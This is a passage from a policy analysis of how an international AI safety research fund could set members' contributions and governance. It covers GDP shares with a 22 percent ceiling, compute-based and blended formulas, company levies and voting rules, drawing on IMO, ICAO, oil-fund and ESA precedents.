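The table applies the plain formula to the example fund, using the IMF's October 2026 figures. The last two columns add a 22 percent ceiling and spread the excess over the other members in proportion to their GDP.

| Country | GDP in 2026 ($ billion) | Share by GDP | Bill ($ million) | Share with ceiling | Bill with ceiling ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32,642 | 40.3% | 80.7 | 22.0% | 44.0 |
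| China | 21,546 | 26.6% | 53.3 | 22.0% | 44.0 |
| Germany | 5,471 | 6.8% | 13.5 | 11.5% | 22.9 |
| Japan | 4,342 | 5.4% | 10.7 | 9.1% | 18.2 |
| United Kingdom | 4,268 | 5.3% | 10.6 | 8.9% | 17.9 |
| France | 3,554 | 4.4% | 8.8 | 7.4% | 14.9 |
| Canada | 2,490 | 3.1% | 6.2 | 5.2% | 10.4 |
| South Korea | 2,246 | 2.8% | 5.6 | 4.7% | 9.4 |
| Australia | 2,111 | 2.6% | 5.2 | 4.4% | 8.8 |
| Netherlands | 1,424 | 1.8% | 3.5 | 3.0% | 6.0 |
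| Singapore | 668 | 0.8% | 1.7 | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| Kenya | 151 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| Total | 80,914 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ceiling lowers the United States' contribution by $36.7 million and China's by $9.3 million, and it raises the contributions of the other ten countries by 70 percent. The United States then pays $1.35 per million dollars of GDP, China pays $2.04, and the other ten pay $4.19. Kenya would pay at three times the American rate, which is hard to reconcile with capacity to pay.

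The UN spreads the amount above the ceiling across a membership of 193 countries. In a fund with twelve members, including the two largest economies, the other ten would have to cover all of it. If the fund instead left the excess uncollected and charged those ten only their GDP shares, it would raise $154 million rather than $200 million.

A higher ceiling would ease the burden on the ten but create a problem with China. With a ceiling of 30 percent, China would start below the limit, at 26.6 percent, but its part of the American excess would take it to 31.2 percent. The fund would then have to cap China as well and spread the excess again. The ten would pay $80 million between them, and China would pay $60 million, which is $6.7 million more than it would pay with no ceiling. Beijing would presumably refuse, since the extra money would only finance an American discount.

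A ceiling would make the fund less dependent on the United States. If the United States stopped paying, the fund would still have to recalculate everyone else's share, but it would be short $44 million rather than $81 million. Congress is also very unlikely to accept a 40 percent share, given that it fought for years to get its UN share down from 25 percent to 22. The United States probably won't join without a ceiling, though the other members should know how much more they would pay because of it.

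Kenya's share is much easier to fix. With the ceiling in place, the UN's discount would cut its bill from about $630,000 to about $210,000. Covering the difference would cost the nine other uncapped members about $47,000 each on average. The UN's floor would be of little use here, since 0.001 percent of $200 million is $2,000, which is hardly worth collecting. If the fund later admits many small countries, a flat minimum of perhaps $50,000 would ensure that every member that votes on the budget has contributed a noticeable amount.

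### Charging the European Union without charging its members twice

The EU belongs to the Network in its own right. If it also paid into the fund, the simple formula would count some income twice.

If the EU joined as a thirteenth payer and the fund charged it on its whole GDP of $22.8 trillion, with no ceiling, it would owe $44 million. France, Germany and the Netherlands would together owe $20.2 million directly. But the EU's money comes largely from its members, roughly in proportion to their incomes, and these three account for 46 percent of its GDP, so they would also provide about $20.2 million of the EU's payment. Their total would be $40.3 million, compared with $25.8 million if the EU stayed out.

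One solution is to send the EU a single bill for all 27 members and not bill the three governments separately. That bill would be $48.9 million, or 24.5 percent of the budget, which is over a 22 percent ceiling. France and Germany would also have to let the EU represent them, and they may not want to.

Charging the EU only for the 24 members that do not pay the fund themselves would be unfair to the other three. The EU's bill would be $26.5 million, and because the EU would pay it from its common budget, those three countries would still provide about $12 million of it.

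A credit works better. The fund works out how much of the EU's payment came from each country and deducts that amount from the country's own bill. If the EU paid $20 million, Germany would get a credit of about $4.8 million, France $3.1 million and the Netherlands $1.2 million. The remaining $10.8 million would be new money from the other 24 members. The fund would need to agree with the Commission on how to split the payment, but the EU already publishes what each country puts into its budget.

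If the EU mainly wants a seat, a flat fee is simpler still. The UN climate convention charges the EU 2.5 percent on top of its members' dues. In the example fund, that would be $5 million, of which the three EU members would indirectly pay about $2.3 million. That overlap is tolerable in the early years, and the fund could open without first negotiating a credit.

### Is income the right measure?

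Income has strong practical advantages as a basis for shares. The IMF publishes GDP figures for nearly every country twice a year, so the fund would not have to collect any data. Treasuries know the method from their UN dues, and the Montreal Protocol's fund uses the UN scale directly. Governments also have little reason to falsify their GDP to lower their contributions. If Germany understated its economy by 1 percent, or $55 billion, it would save $126,000 a year under the plain formula but would alarm its lenders.

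Governments could still argue over how to measure national income. The UN's committee cites an expert finding that, in theory, gross national disposable income is the best measure of capacity to pay. It includes transfers such as the money that migrants send home. But the committee is still asking governments to submit the figures, so the UN uses GNI. The choice of exchange rates matters even more. If the fund measured economies by what money buys locally, China would replace the United States as the largest payer. The founders would have to settle the method once, in the founding agreement, and shares could then be calculated by formula.

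A more basic objection is that national income does not measure how much of the risk a country creates, so a country with a large economy and a small AI industry pays for dangers that come mostly from elsewhere. Under the plain formula, Germany pays 28 percent more than Britain, although Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories.

One reply is that safety research protects people who use AI or could suffer from its misuse, as well as the countries that build it, and GDP roughly measures how much a country has to lose. Another is that national income matches the location of the AI industry better than one might expect, at least among the largest economies. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and would pay 67 percent of the fund under the plain formula. A ceiling of 22 percent per country would reduce their combined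 share to 44 percent, which considerably weakens the second reply. A founder who thinks that those who create the risk should pay for it therefore has more reason to object to the ceiling than to the use of GDP.

The UN scale's delays are a more practical worry. The yen has lost a lot of value since the years on which the current scale is based. If the fund rescaled the UN's percentages to its twelve members and applied the ceiling, Japan would owe $8.4 million more than it would on current GDP ($26.6 million instead of $18.2 million), and Britain would owe $2.6 million less. Adopting the UN's scale can add a further delay. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization charged China 15.256 percent in 2025, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025), when China's share at the UN had already risen to 20 percent. On a $200 million budget, the difference would be $9.5 million.

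A treaty body with a small budget can use the UN scale with little trouble. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) recalculates the UN's percentages for its own parties and applies the 22 percent ceiling again. Afghanistan's share rises from 0.005 to 0.007 percent, which came to $916 for 2025. An outdated exchange rate hardly matters for a bill that small, but the example fund is large enough for it to matter.

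Using the newest forecast every year would remove the delay but make the shares less stable. In April 2026 the IMF expected Britain's economy to overtake Japan's in 2029. By October it had moved the date to 2027, partly because of the weak yen, according to the Xinhua report *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (张, 2026). A revision like this would lower Japan's bill, but the other members would have to justify higher bills to their parliaments.

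A reasonable compromise is to average the latest three years of IMF figures and fix the shares for a whole replenishment round. For a round starting in 2027, the figures would be about two years old at the start and four at the end. A fast-growing country's share would still jump between rounds, though by less than at the UN. A rule that no share may rise by more than a fifth between rounds would limit the jumps further. The UN's committee opposes such limits because they let a fast-growing country underpay for years, but a small fund that needs to keep its members might accept this.

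Income-based shares can also require large contributions from countries that do little AI research. None of the twelve is a very good example, but Mexico would be if it joined. Its economy is nearly as large as South Korea's, so under the plain formula it would owe $5.2 million a year and South Korea $5.4 million. South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips depend on, while Mexico has no leading AI company. Mexico would probably win few grants, so its finance ministry could fairly describe the fund as a subsidy to foreign universities.

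Even countries with strong research would pay much more than they have chosen to pay so far. Canada gave the Alignment Project about $730,000. Each year it would owe $6.2 million under the plain formula, or $10.4 million under the version with a ceiling.

Part of the answer is that these countries use AI too, and will get the research whether or not their own scientists do it. But that also gives them a reason to free-ride, since they could get the research without paying for it. The discount for low income per head would help neither country, since even Mexico's income per head is slightly above the world average on the IMF's 2026 figures.

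Applying the formula to a smaller sum helps more. If income-based dues covered only the $10 million secretariat, Mexico would owe about $260,000 and Canada about $300,000 under the plain formula. Among the original twelve, the ceiling would shift only $2.3 million from the two largest economies to the other ten, and Kenya would owe about $32,000 even without a discount. With sums this small, the faults of GDP as a measure don't justify a long negotiation. They matter for the other $190 million, where an error of a few percentage points can cost a country more than its whole share of the secretariat.

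## Setting shares by AI industry size or compute

A country's income is a poor measure of the danger its AI industry creates or of what it earns from AI. The fund could instead charge members by the size of their AI industry or the compute they hold, as other international bodies base charges on ships, flights and oil. On the best available figures, the United States would pay about four-fifths of the example fund's costs under a formula based on compute alone. But those figures leave out the ten smaller payers, and a 22 percent ceiling on any country's share would cancel the effect of using compute.

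### Why the AI powers might owe more

One argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to study it, known in environmental law as the polluter pays principle. If an American company's model helps someone attack a hospital in Nairobi, Kenyans suffer the harm while the company keeps its revenue. Charging countries for the risk they create would make them bear some of that cost, and a country's share would rise as its AI industry grew.

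Charges can't be based on the risk each company creates, because nobody can measure it. A charge on chips or revenue would divide the fund's costs but give companies no reason to be more careful, since a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

The other argument is that those who profit most from AI have the most to gain from making it safe. Italy closed its nuclear plants after the Chernobyl accident, even though Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design, and every AI developer could similarly lose customers after a serious AI accident. Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The example fund's $200 million is less than 0.03 percent of that.

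This second argument also applies to countries that profit from AI without building leading models. South Korea sells memory for AI chips and the Netherlands sells the machines that print the chips, so both would lose business if an accident stopped data centre construction. It is harder to claim that either creates much of the risk. Founders who rely on both arguments will therefore disagree about what to measure.

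### How ships, flights and oil pay

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, charges its members mainly by the size of their fleets. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) divides 2.94 percent of the budget equally and roughly another tenth by the UN scale, simplified into ten categories. It divides the remaining 85 percent or so by tonnage, with one share for every 1,000 tons of registered shipping above the first 50,000. The details may have changed since, but Lloyd's List's *The Daily View* still describes dues as depending on a country's economy and its fleet.

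Under this system, Liberia owed £5.5 million of the IMO's £37.5 million budget for 2025, or 15 percent, according to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*. But it pays at most 0.01 percent of the UN's regular budget because it is one of the least developed countries. Panama and the Marshall Islands also pay large shares to the IMO because their ship registries rank second and third in the world, according to Lloyd's List. These countries can afford their dues because foreign shipowners pay them fees to fly their flags.

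IMO members also mostly pay their dues. The IMO collected almost 98 percent of its dues for 2024, according to Ships & Ports' *IMO to Spend £86.88m in 2026 and 2027*. Lloyd's List counted 49 countries in arrears before a recent council election, but some owed very little, such as Yemen, which owed £9.45. Members more than a year late normally cannot vote or stand in the council election.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives activity less weight. About three-quarters of a member's share depends on its capacity to pay, and about a quarter on how much its airlines fly, which ICAO measures as the tonnes they can carry times the distance flown. Countries with large airlines for their size, such as Singapore, pay more than their income alone would require, but no small country pays a seventh of the budget, as Liberia does at the IMO.

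The oil spill compensation funds directly bill any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year. IOPC Funds (2025) describes two charges. Companies pay into a General Fund, which covers administration and smaller claims, based on the oil they received the year before. After a large spill, the funds set up a separate account and charge companies based on the oil they received in the year before the accident, so no company can reduce its bill by importing less afterwards. For the Bow Jubail spill in Rotterdam, member governments levied £6.5 million, due in March 2026, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*.

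Oil spill compensation uses both arguments in turn. The shipowner's insurance pays first because the ship caused the spill, and the oil importers cover what is left because they benefit from the trade.

All three systems count things that are hard to hide, and AI has no equivalent yet. Large ships appear in public registers, airlines publish their timetables, and imported oil passes through customs at ports.

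### Four ways to measure an AI industry

Private investment is the easiest figure to find. Brookings cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts American private investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and China's at $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. A formula based on private investment would therefore undercharge any government that finances its AI industry itself.

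Revenue fits the argument about profit better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But Chinese companies earn part of their AI income indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and a treasury would struggle to work out how much of an advertising sale is due to AI.

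The fund could also count compute, either by where the chips are located or by who owns them. The table compares these measures, using ownership estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. It also includes GDP and the number of notable models, which Brookings takes from South Korea's science ministry.

| Measure | United States | China | China's part of the two countries' total | Source |
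|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% | Brookings |
| World compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | 7% | Epoch AI |
| AI revenue of leading companies | 100 (index) | about 10 | 9% | Epoch AI |
| World compute by location, added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 12% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 37% | Brookings |
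| GDP, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $21.5 trillion | 40% | IMF |

The choice of measure greatly changes how much China pays. Under the plain GDP formula, the two countries owe $134 million of the example fund's $200 million, and China owes $53 million of that. If they split the same $134 million in proportion to private investment, China would pay less than $6 million.

The count of notable models is evidence against using compute to measure risk. China produced more than a third of the two countries' notable models with about an eighth of their compute. Chinese companies also release the weights of many of their models, so people elsewhere can run them on chips that Chinese companies don't own. But counting models has its own problems, since a small specialised model counts as much as the most capable one in the world.

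### The origin of the 75 and 15 percent

The 90 percent that Abecassis and colleagues gave is the sum of two figures often cited in discussions of AI and geopolitics: the United States has 75 percent of the world's compute, and China has 15 percent. Both figures come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identified about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and other public sources, and added up their performance by country.

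The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, although Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also warn that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available remotely. Others often overlook this warning. For example, a slide from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), presents the American share of 75 percent as compute that the United States controls. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch AI's data, was more careful and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

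A better source has been available since October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI tracked them through customs records and added China's domestic production. This gives the 72 and 10 percent in the table. The American share is still rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

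The same report shows that a country's share depends heavily on the unit used. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their computing power, because many of its chips are less capable. Measured by electricity, its share is about 11 percent, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. If the fund's founding agreement referred simply to "chips", China would have a good reason to renegotiate it.

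### What the twelve would owe by compute

The formula is the same as for GDP, with compute in place of income. The blended version gives GDP a weight of 70 percent and compute a weight of 30 percent, which is close to ICAO's mixture:

blended share = 0.7 × GDP share + 0.3 × compute share

According to Epoch AI's October figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have 18 percent of the world's compute. The figures do not show how much of this belongs to the example fund's other ten payers, and some of it is certainly in countries that are not payers, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The table assumes that the ten have half of it, or 9 percent of the world total, which is a guess. It divides that share among them by GDP because no better measure is available.

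| Country | Share by compute | Bill by compute ($ million) | Blended share | Blended bill ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.1% | 158.2 | 52.0% | 104.0 |
| China | 11.0% | 22.0 | 21.9% | 43.9 |
| Germany* | 2.0% | 4.0 | 5.3% | 10.7 |
| Japan* | 1.6% | 3.2 | 4.2% | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom* | 1.6% | 3.2 | 4.2% | 8.3 |
| France* | 1.3% | 2.6 | 3.5% | 6.9 |
| Canada* | 0.9% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 4.9 |
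| South Korea* | 0.8% | 1.7 | 2.2% | 4.4 |
| Australia* | 0.8% | 1.6 | 2.1% | 4.1 |
| Netherlands* | 0.5% | 1.1 | 1.4% | 2.8 |
| Singapore* | 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Kenya* | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 100% | 200 |

(An asterisk marks a country whose compute is an assumption. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The American bill does not depend much on the guess about how much compute the ten have. If they had all of the remaining 18 percent, the United States would owe $144 million by compute, and if they had only 5 percent, $166 million. Under the blend it would owe between $100 million and $106 million. The individual bills of the ten are far less reliable, because Singapore probably has much more compute than would be expected from its GDP, and Kenya much less.

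Under the blend, the United States would pay $23 million more than under the plain GDP formula, China $9 million less, and the other ten contributors a combined $14 million less. The blend does not yet address Germany's complaint that it would pay more than Britain, because the figures that would distinguish the two countries are missing.

China would owe less partly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Each time the United States tightened the controls, China's share of the fund would tend to fall and the American share would tend to rise, which would probably be hard to defend in a Senate budget hearing.

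With a ceiling of 22 percent, the United States and China would owe $44 million each and the other ten $112 million together, whether shares followed GDP, compute or the blend. If shares followed compute alone, the ceiling would double China's bill from $22 million to $44 million. A fund with such a low ceiling therefore has no reason to include compute in its formula, except perhaps to divide the $112 million among the ten.

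The founders could apply the ceiling only to the GDP part of the blend. The United States would then owe $78 million, China $37 million and the ten $84 million. This is a fair compromise on paper, but the United States would owe almost as much as it would under GDP with no ceiling, so the ceiling would no longer serve its purpose.

### Whose chips are they?

Suppose an American cloud company opens a data centre in the Netherlands with 1 percent of the twelve countries' total compute. If the fund sets contributions by compute alone and counts chips by location, the Dutch bill rises by $2 million, roughly tripling. If it counts chips by the owner's country, the United States pays instead. Under the blend, the data centre adds $600,000 to the bill.

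AI companies often have their headquarters in one country and operate in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine kinds of position in the AI supply chain, but only one kind of activity takes place on Swiss territory. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one kind of position, while four kinds of activity take place there. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity proves that a government controls the activity.

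Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI calculates from its records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone has about a quarter. Some of these companies' chips are outside the United States, and other American companies also own chips, so counting compute by owner instead of location would probably raise the American contribution.

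A country's share can also depend on whether the rule counts the chips located there or the chips its companies use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. This hardly affects national shares when the user and the cloud company are both American. It matters more in Malaysia, where ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* described about three gigawatts of new data centre capacity, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If Malaysia joined the fund, a rule based on location would charge it for those companies' computing, while a rule based on use would charge China.

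Use is the right measure for the argument about risk, because the danger comes from what a developer does with the chips. It is also the only one of the three measures that would charge Britain for DeepMind's work on American machines. But cloud companies keep their customers' usage confidential, and a fund cannot base a bill on figures that only the cloud company knows. Location is the most practical basis for charging governments, since a government can at least inspect and tax a data center on its own territory.

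### Hidden chips and outdated figures

Even the location of compute is uncertain where smuggling is common. Epoch AI estimated how many restricted chips had entered China through 2025 by combining evidence of diversion from legal sales with evidence of resale inside China. Its estimate was the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors, about a third of all Chinese compute, but the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total was just over 15 million at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the range spans almost 9 percent of the world's compute. If compute alone decided the shares in the example fund, that uncertainty could change China's bill by more than $15 million a year.

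Official records do not settle such questions. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), American policymakers are increasingly interested in methods that let regulators check where a chip is. Those methods would also help the fund if they worked, but Beijing probably would not accept a bill based on them.

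Honestly reported figures also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by the Epoch AI researcher You. If total installed computing power grows at the same pace, the chips the fund counts at the start of a three-year round will provide only about 6 percent of the total at the end. A country that builds several large data centres in the meantime would pay far too little until the next round.

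Companies seem very unlikely to move their data centres to avoid the charge, though some founders may worry that they would, as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper, estimates that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, and finds that modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel out savings from cheap electricity. A charge of a few hundredths of a percent of what companies invest is too small compared with these differences to persuade anyone to move.

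Governments have a much stronger reason to understate their compute than their GDP. Understating GDP alarms a country's lenders, but lenders don't monitor its official count of AI chips, and a government can justify secrecy about compute on security grounds. The fund should therefore not rely on members' own reports. It could publish an outside estimate based on customs records from both the exporting and importing countries, and charge members on that basis. Members could dispute figures they think are too high by producing audited accounts, but they won't report figures that are too low.

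Sorting countries into broad bands would make small errors in the compute data less important. The IMO already uses bands for the part of its dues that follows the UN scale. In the example fund, the blend splits $60 million among members by compute. Suppose a country with more than half of the world's compute counts as 20 units, one with between 3 and 50 percent as 5 units, every other member as 1 unit, and Kenya as none. The United States would pay $35.3 million of the $60 million, China $8.8 million and the other nine $1.8 million each. Every estimate of China's share mentioned so far falls in the middle band, so members would not have to agree on how many chips smugglers brought in. The result is crude, since Singapore would pay as much as Germany for this part and the United States would pay $12 million less than its measured compute would require. Bands are still preferable to percentages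 that look exact but are partly guesses.

### Billing the companies

The fund could avoid some of these arguments by charging AI companies instead of governments. In a similar proposal for shipping, 47 countries and the International Chamber of Shipping asked the IMO in January 2025 to charge every ship a yearly fee for its greenhouse gas emissions and put the money into a new fund (Wilson, 2025, *Coalition of 47 nations propose an IMO-mandated flat fuel levy*). Governments provisionally agreed on a different scheme that spring, but in October, under heavy American pressure, they postponed deciding whether to adopt it.

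An international body has no power to tax. The oil funds can invoice companies because each member country agreed to require payment when it joined and wrote that requirement into national law. An AI levy would also need legislation in every participating country.

Once the laws existed, national tax offices could collect the money and pass it on, or the fund could invoice the companies directly. Tax offices have the staff and the powers, but the money would then go through a national budget, where a government could hold it back as easily as it holds back dues. Direct invoices would avoid that risk, though the fund would have to sue a company that refused to pay.

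Owned compute would be a convenient basis for the invoices because there would be few to send. If every owner paid in proportion to its share, the five largest American owners would provide $142 million of the $200 million, including about $50 million from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay little directly, but the companies that rent them compute would presumably pass on the cost. Even these shares are estimates, which Epoch AI bases partly on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

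Most of that money would arrive only if the United States took part. If it refused, members could copy the oil funds, which charge companies for the oil they receive in a member country, wherever the companies are based. Members could similarly charge for AI services sold in their countries. American companies would pay for their business in Britain or Japan without any vote in Congress. The US government would probably see this as a tax aimed at American companies. Canada withdrew its tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

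A levy differs from a donation even when the same company pays the same amount. OpenAI decided whether to support the Alignment Project, when, and with how much. Under a levy, the law would set these terms, and a company could not stop paying because the fund had published an embarrassing result about its model. Its competitors would pay at the same rate, so paying would not put it at a disadvantage. Companies would ask to deduct their existing donations and spending on their own safety research from the levy. The fund should refuse, because a company that deducted its own research would in effect be paying the levy to itself.

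The oil funds' special charges after an accident are also worth copying. If an AI system caused serious harm, the fund could charge companies for an investigation according to the compute they owned in the year before. Such a charge would be easier to defend in public than a standing tax, and companies would pay nothing between accidents. But it would not pay for research that might prevent the first accident.

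A levy needs new laws, so it could not finance the first grants. The founding agreement could still allow each government to raise its share from the companies that operate data centres on its territory, as Liberia in effect does with shipowners. Britain or Japan could then introduce a small levy when its parliament was ready, without waiting for the other eleven governments.

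## Who controls the money and where it is spent

A government that pays tens of millions of dollars a year into a fund will want some control over how the fund spends it. Most funders ask for votes on the board, and many also want to choose the research topics or see grants go to their own researchers. The fund can give funders votes on its budget without much harm to the research, but it should be far more careful about letting governments or companies influence individual grants, because researchers may want to study a funder's own companies.

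### What payers ask for

A vote on the fund's spending lets a finance minister tell parliament that the country helps decide where its money goes. It also gives large contributors a say over budgets they mostly fund. Votes on budget totals and research priorities rarely hurt research quality, but votes on individual projects are more dangerous because a diplomat may well judge a proposal by whom it would embarrass.

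Earmarks give a donor more precise control, but Curl points out that staff have to spend time soliciting and reporting to each donor, and that earmarks let donors bypass the board. Some donors, for example, forbid an organisation to spend their money in countries they have sanctioned. Curl recommends three rules proposed by Kristina Daugirdas: every earmarked project needs a minimum number of donors, no donor may pay more than a set percentage of a programme's cost, and the organisation decides in advance which restrictions it will accept. A donor could then limit its money to vaccines, but not to vaccines made in its own country. By that standard, the Alignment Project should have refused Canada's contribution, which only Canadian researchers could use. A new fund probably can't be so strict in its first year or two.

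Grants for a country's own researchers are the easiest benefit to defend at home, but they reduce research quality the most, because weaker proposals displace better ones. They can also make the research less independent. Scientists who get most of their other funding from their own government may hesitate to criticise that country's companies, and a national quota makes it harder for the fund to give that work to researchers abroad.

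### Counting countries and counting money

CERN gives each member one vote, regardless of how much it pays. Curl favours separating votes from payments because it gives developing countries a real voice. In the example fund, where shares are based on GDP and capped at 22 percent, requiring only a simple majority of countries would let the seven smallest contributors set the budget while providing only 26 percent of the money.

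If votes were proportional to payments instead, the United States and China would need only one of Germany, Japan, Britain or France to outvote the other nine members. That alliance is unlikely, but smaller countries would have little reason to join a fund in which three members could overrule the rest.

The GEF combines the two methods. According to the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), its council has 32 seats: 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The council tries to reach consensus first. If it fails, any member can demand a formal vote, and a decision then needs support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from countries that provided 60 percent of the contributions.

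In the example fund, this double majority would require the support of eight of the twelve countries, together contributing at least 60 percent of the money. The United States and China, which together contribute 44 percent, could block a decision jointly but not individually. The ceiling prevents a US veto, which is a better argument for it than any based on fairness. Without it, the United States would pay 40.3 percent and could block any decision, because the other eleven countries' 59.7 percent would fall short of the threshold.

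The GEF counts only contributions that countries have made, so a pledge earns no votes. But it adds them up over the fund's whole history, which favours countries that used to pay. If the United States paid 22 percent of the example fund's costs for three years and then nothing for three years, while the others paid as before, it would still have 12 percent of the money votes. Counting only the current round would avoid this.

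The Global Fund divides its 20 voting seats equally between donors and recipients. The donor half includes one seat for companies and one for private foundations, and the recipient half includes three seats for non-governmental groups and people affected by the diseases the fund fights. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each half, so neither half can outvote the other.

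An AI safety fund has no obvious recipient side, because the countries that pay most would probably also win most of the grants. The nearest equivalent would be countries that use AI but build little of it, along with independent researchers and civil society groups. The company seat is not worth copying. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a milder way to involve outsiders in their planned laboratory. Two independent expert boards would give public feedback on its work, but member countries would keep final control.

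### How the European Space Agency returns the money

The European Space Agency (ESA) gives its payers an unusually firm promise that their money will come home. Each member's companies should receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays, a principle known as geographical return. The industrial policy annex to ESA's founding convention, reproduced in JAXA's *Annex V*, defines a return coefficient:

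return coefficient = country's share of the value of all contracts ÷ country's share of all contributions

The ideal coefficient is 1. ESA gives technologically interesting contracts more weight, so that no country gets only the dull work. It calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every three years. The lower limit may never be below 0.8. If a country falls below the limit, ESA's director general has to propose a remedy within the normal contract rules. If the imbalance persists a year later, the director general has to propose measures that override those rules.

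Companies have to plan around this. ESA tells bidders to balance the nationalities in their teams, and its invitations often specify which countries' companies may bid. It also audits companies to check where they really do the work, paying particular attention to subsidiaries.

European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the return at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. This figure presumably compares euros of contracts with euros paid, and ESA's running costs would explain the gap between them. It can't be the coefficient in the convention, which compares shares, because shares add up to 100 percent and so some countries must be at 1 or above.

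The rule has many critics. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness called it "a source of economic inefficiency" and recommended ending it, according to SpaceNews. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the rule once held the members together and raised a lot of money, but argues that it now limits competition and keeps the industry fragmented.

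Most of the detailed complaints concern the Ariane 6 rocket. European Spaceflight reported that its maker, ArianeGroup, first expected a flight to cost about €70 million, and that the actual cost appears to be well over €100 million. The head of Safran, which co-owns ArianeGroup, blamed subcontractors that governments had imposed on the company. Seven of them had asked for price rises of 50 to 60 percent in 2022. The head of the French space agency also called the return rule a main cause of the rocket's delays and high price, according to European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures*.

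Both men had a reason to blame someone else, and inflation was high in 2022. A supplier with a guaranteed share of the work could plausibly charge more, but these complaints do not show how much of the overrun the rule caused. ESA also takes longer than NASA to process a contract (about 33 weeks compared with 18), but des Dorides and colleagues do not attribute the difference to geographical return.

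NASA's cargo programme is the usual example of the benefits of open competition. According to Bruegel's *Can Europe make its space launch industry competitive?* (2023), NASA paid SpaceX and Orbital $821 million between 2006 and 2013 to help them develop cargo transport. The companies had to find more than half of the development costs elsewhere, and NASA then bought deliveries at fixed prices. The cost of reaching orbit fell substantially. But NASA did not have to persuade 22 governments to contribute, because it spends one country's money.

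The main argument for keeping ESA's geographical return rule is that it brings in public money. Eurospace, the space industry's trade association, describes the rule as the guarantee of that money in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, and finds it hard to imagine what could replace it. ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* criticised Draghi for wanting to remove ESA's funding mechanism without a plan for significant new EU money. In November 2025 members approved ESA contributions of €22.1 billion, so the rule is at least compatible with generous funding.

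ESA is now trying a compromise called fair contribution. Companies form whatever teams they like, and each government then adjusts its payment to match the contracts its companies won (European Spaceflight, *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*). De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reports that some industry officials doubt governments will accept what amounts to subsidising other countries' companies.

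### National quotas for research grants

A return rule would do more damage in a research fund than one would expect from its modest limit. If every member of the example fund had to get back at least 80% of its share, nationality would determine who received $88 million of the $110 million for grants, leaving only $22 million for open competition.

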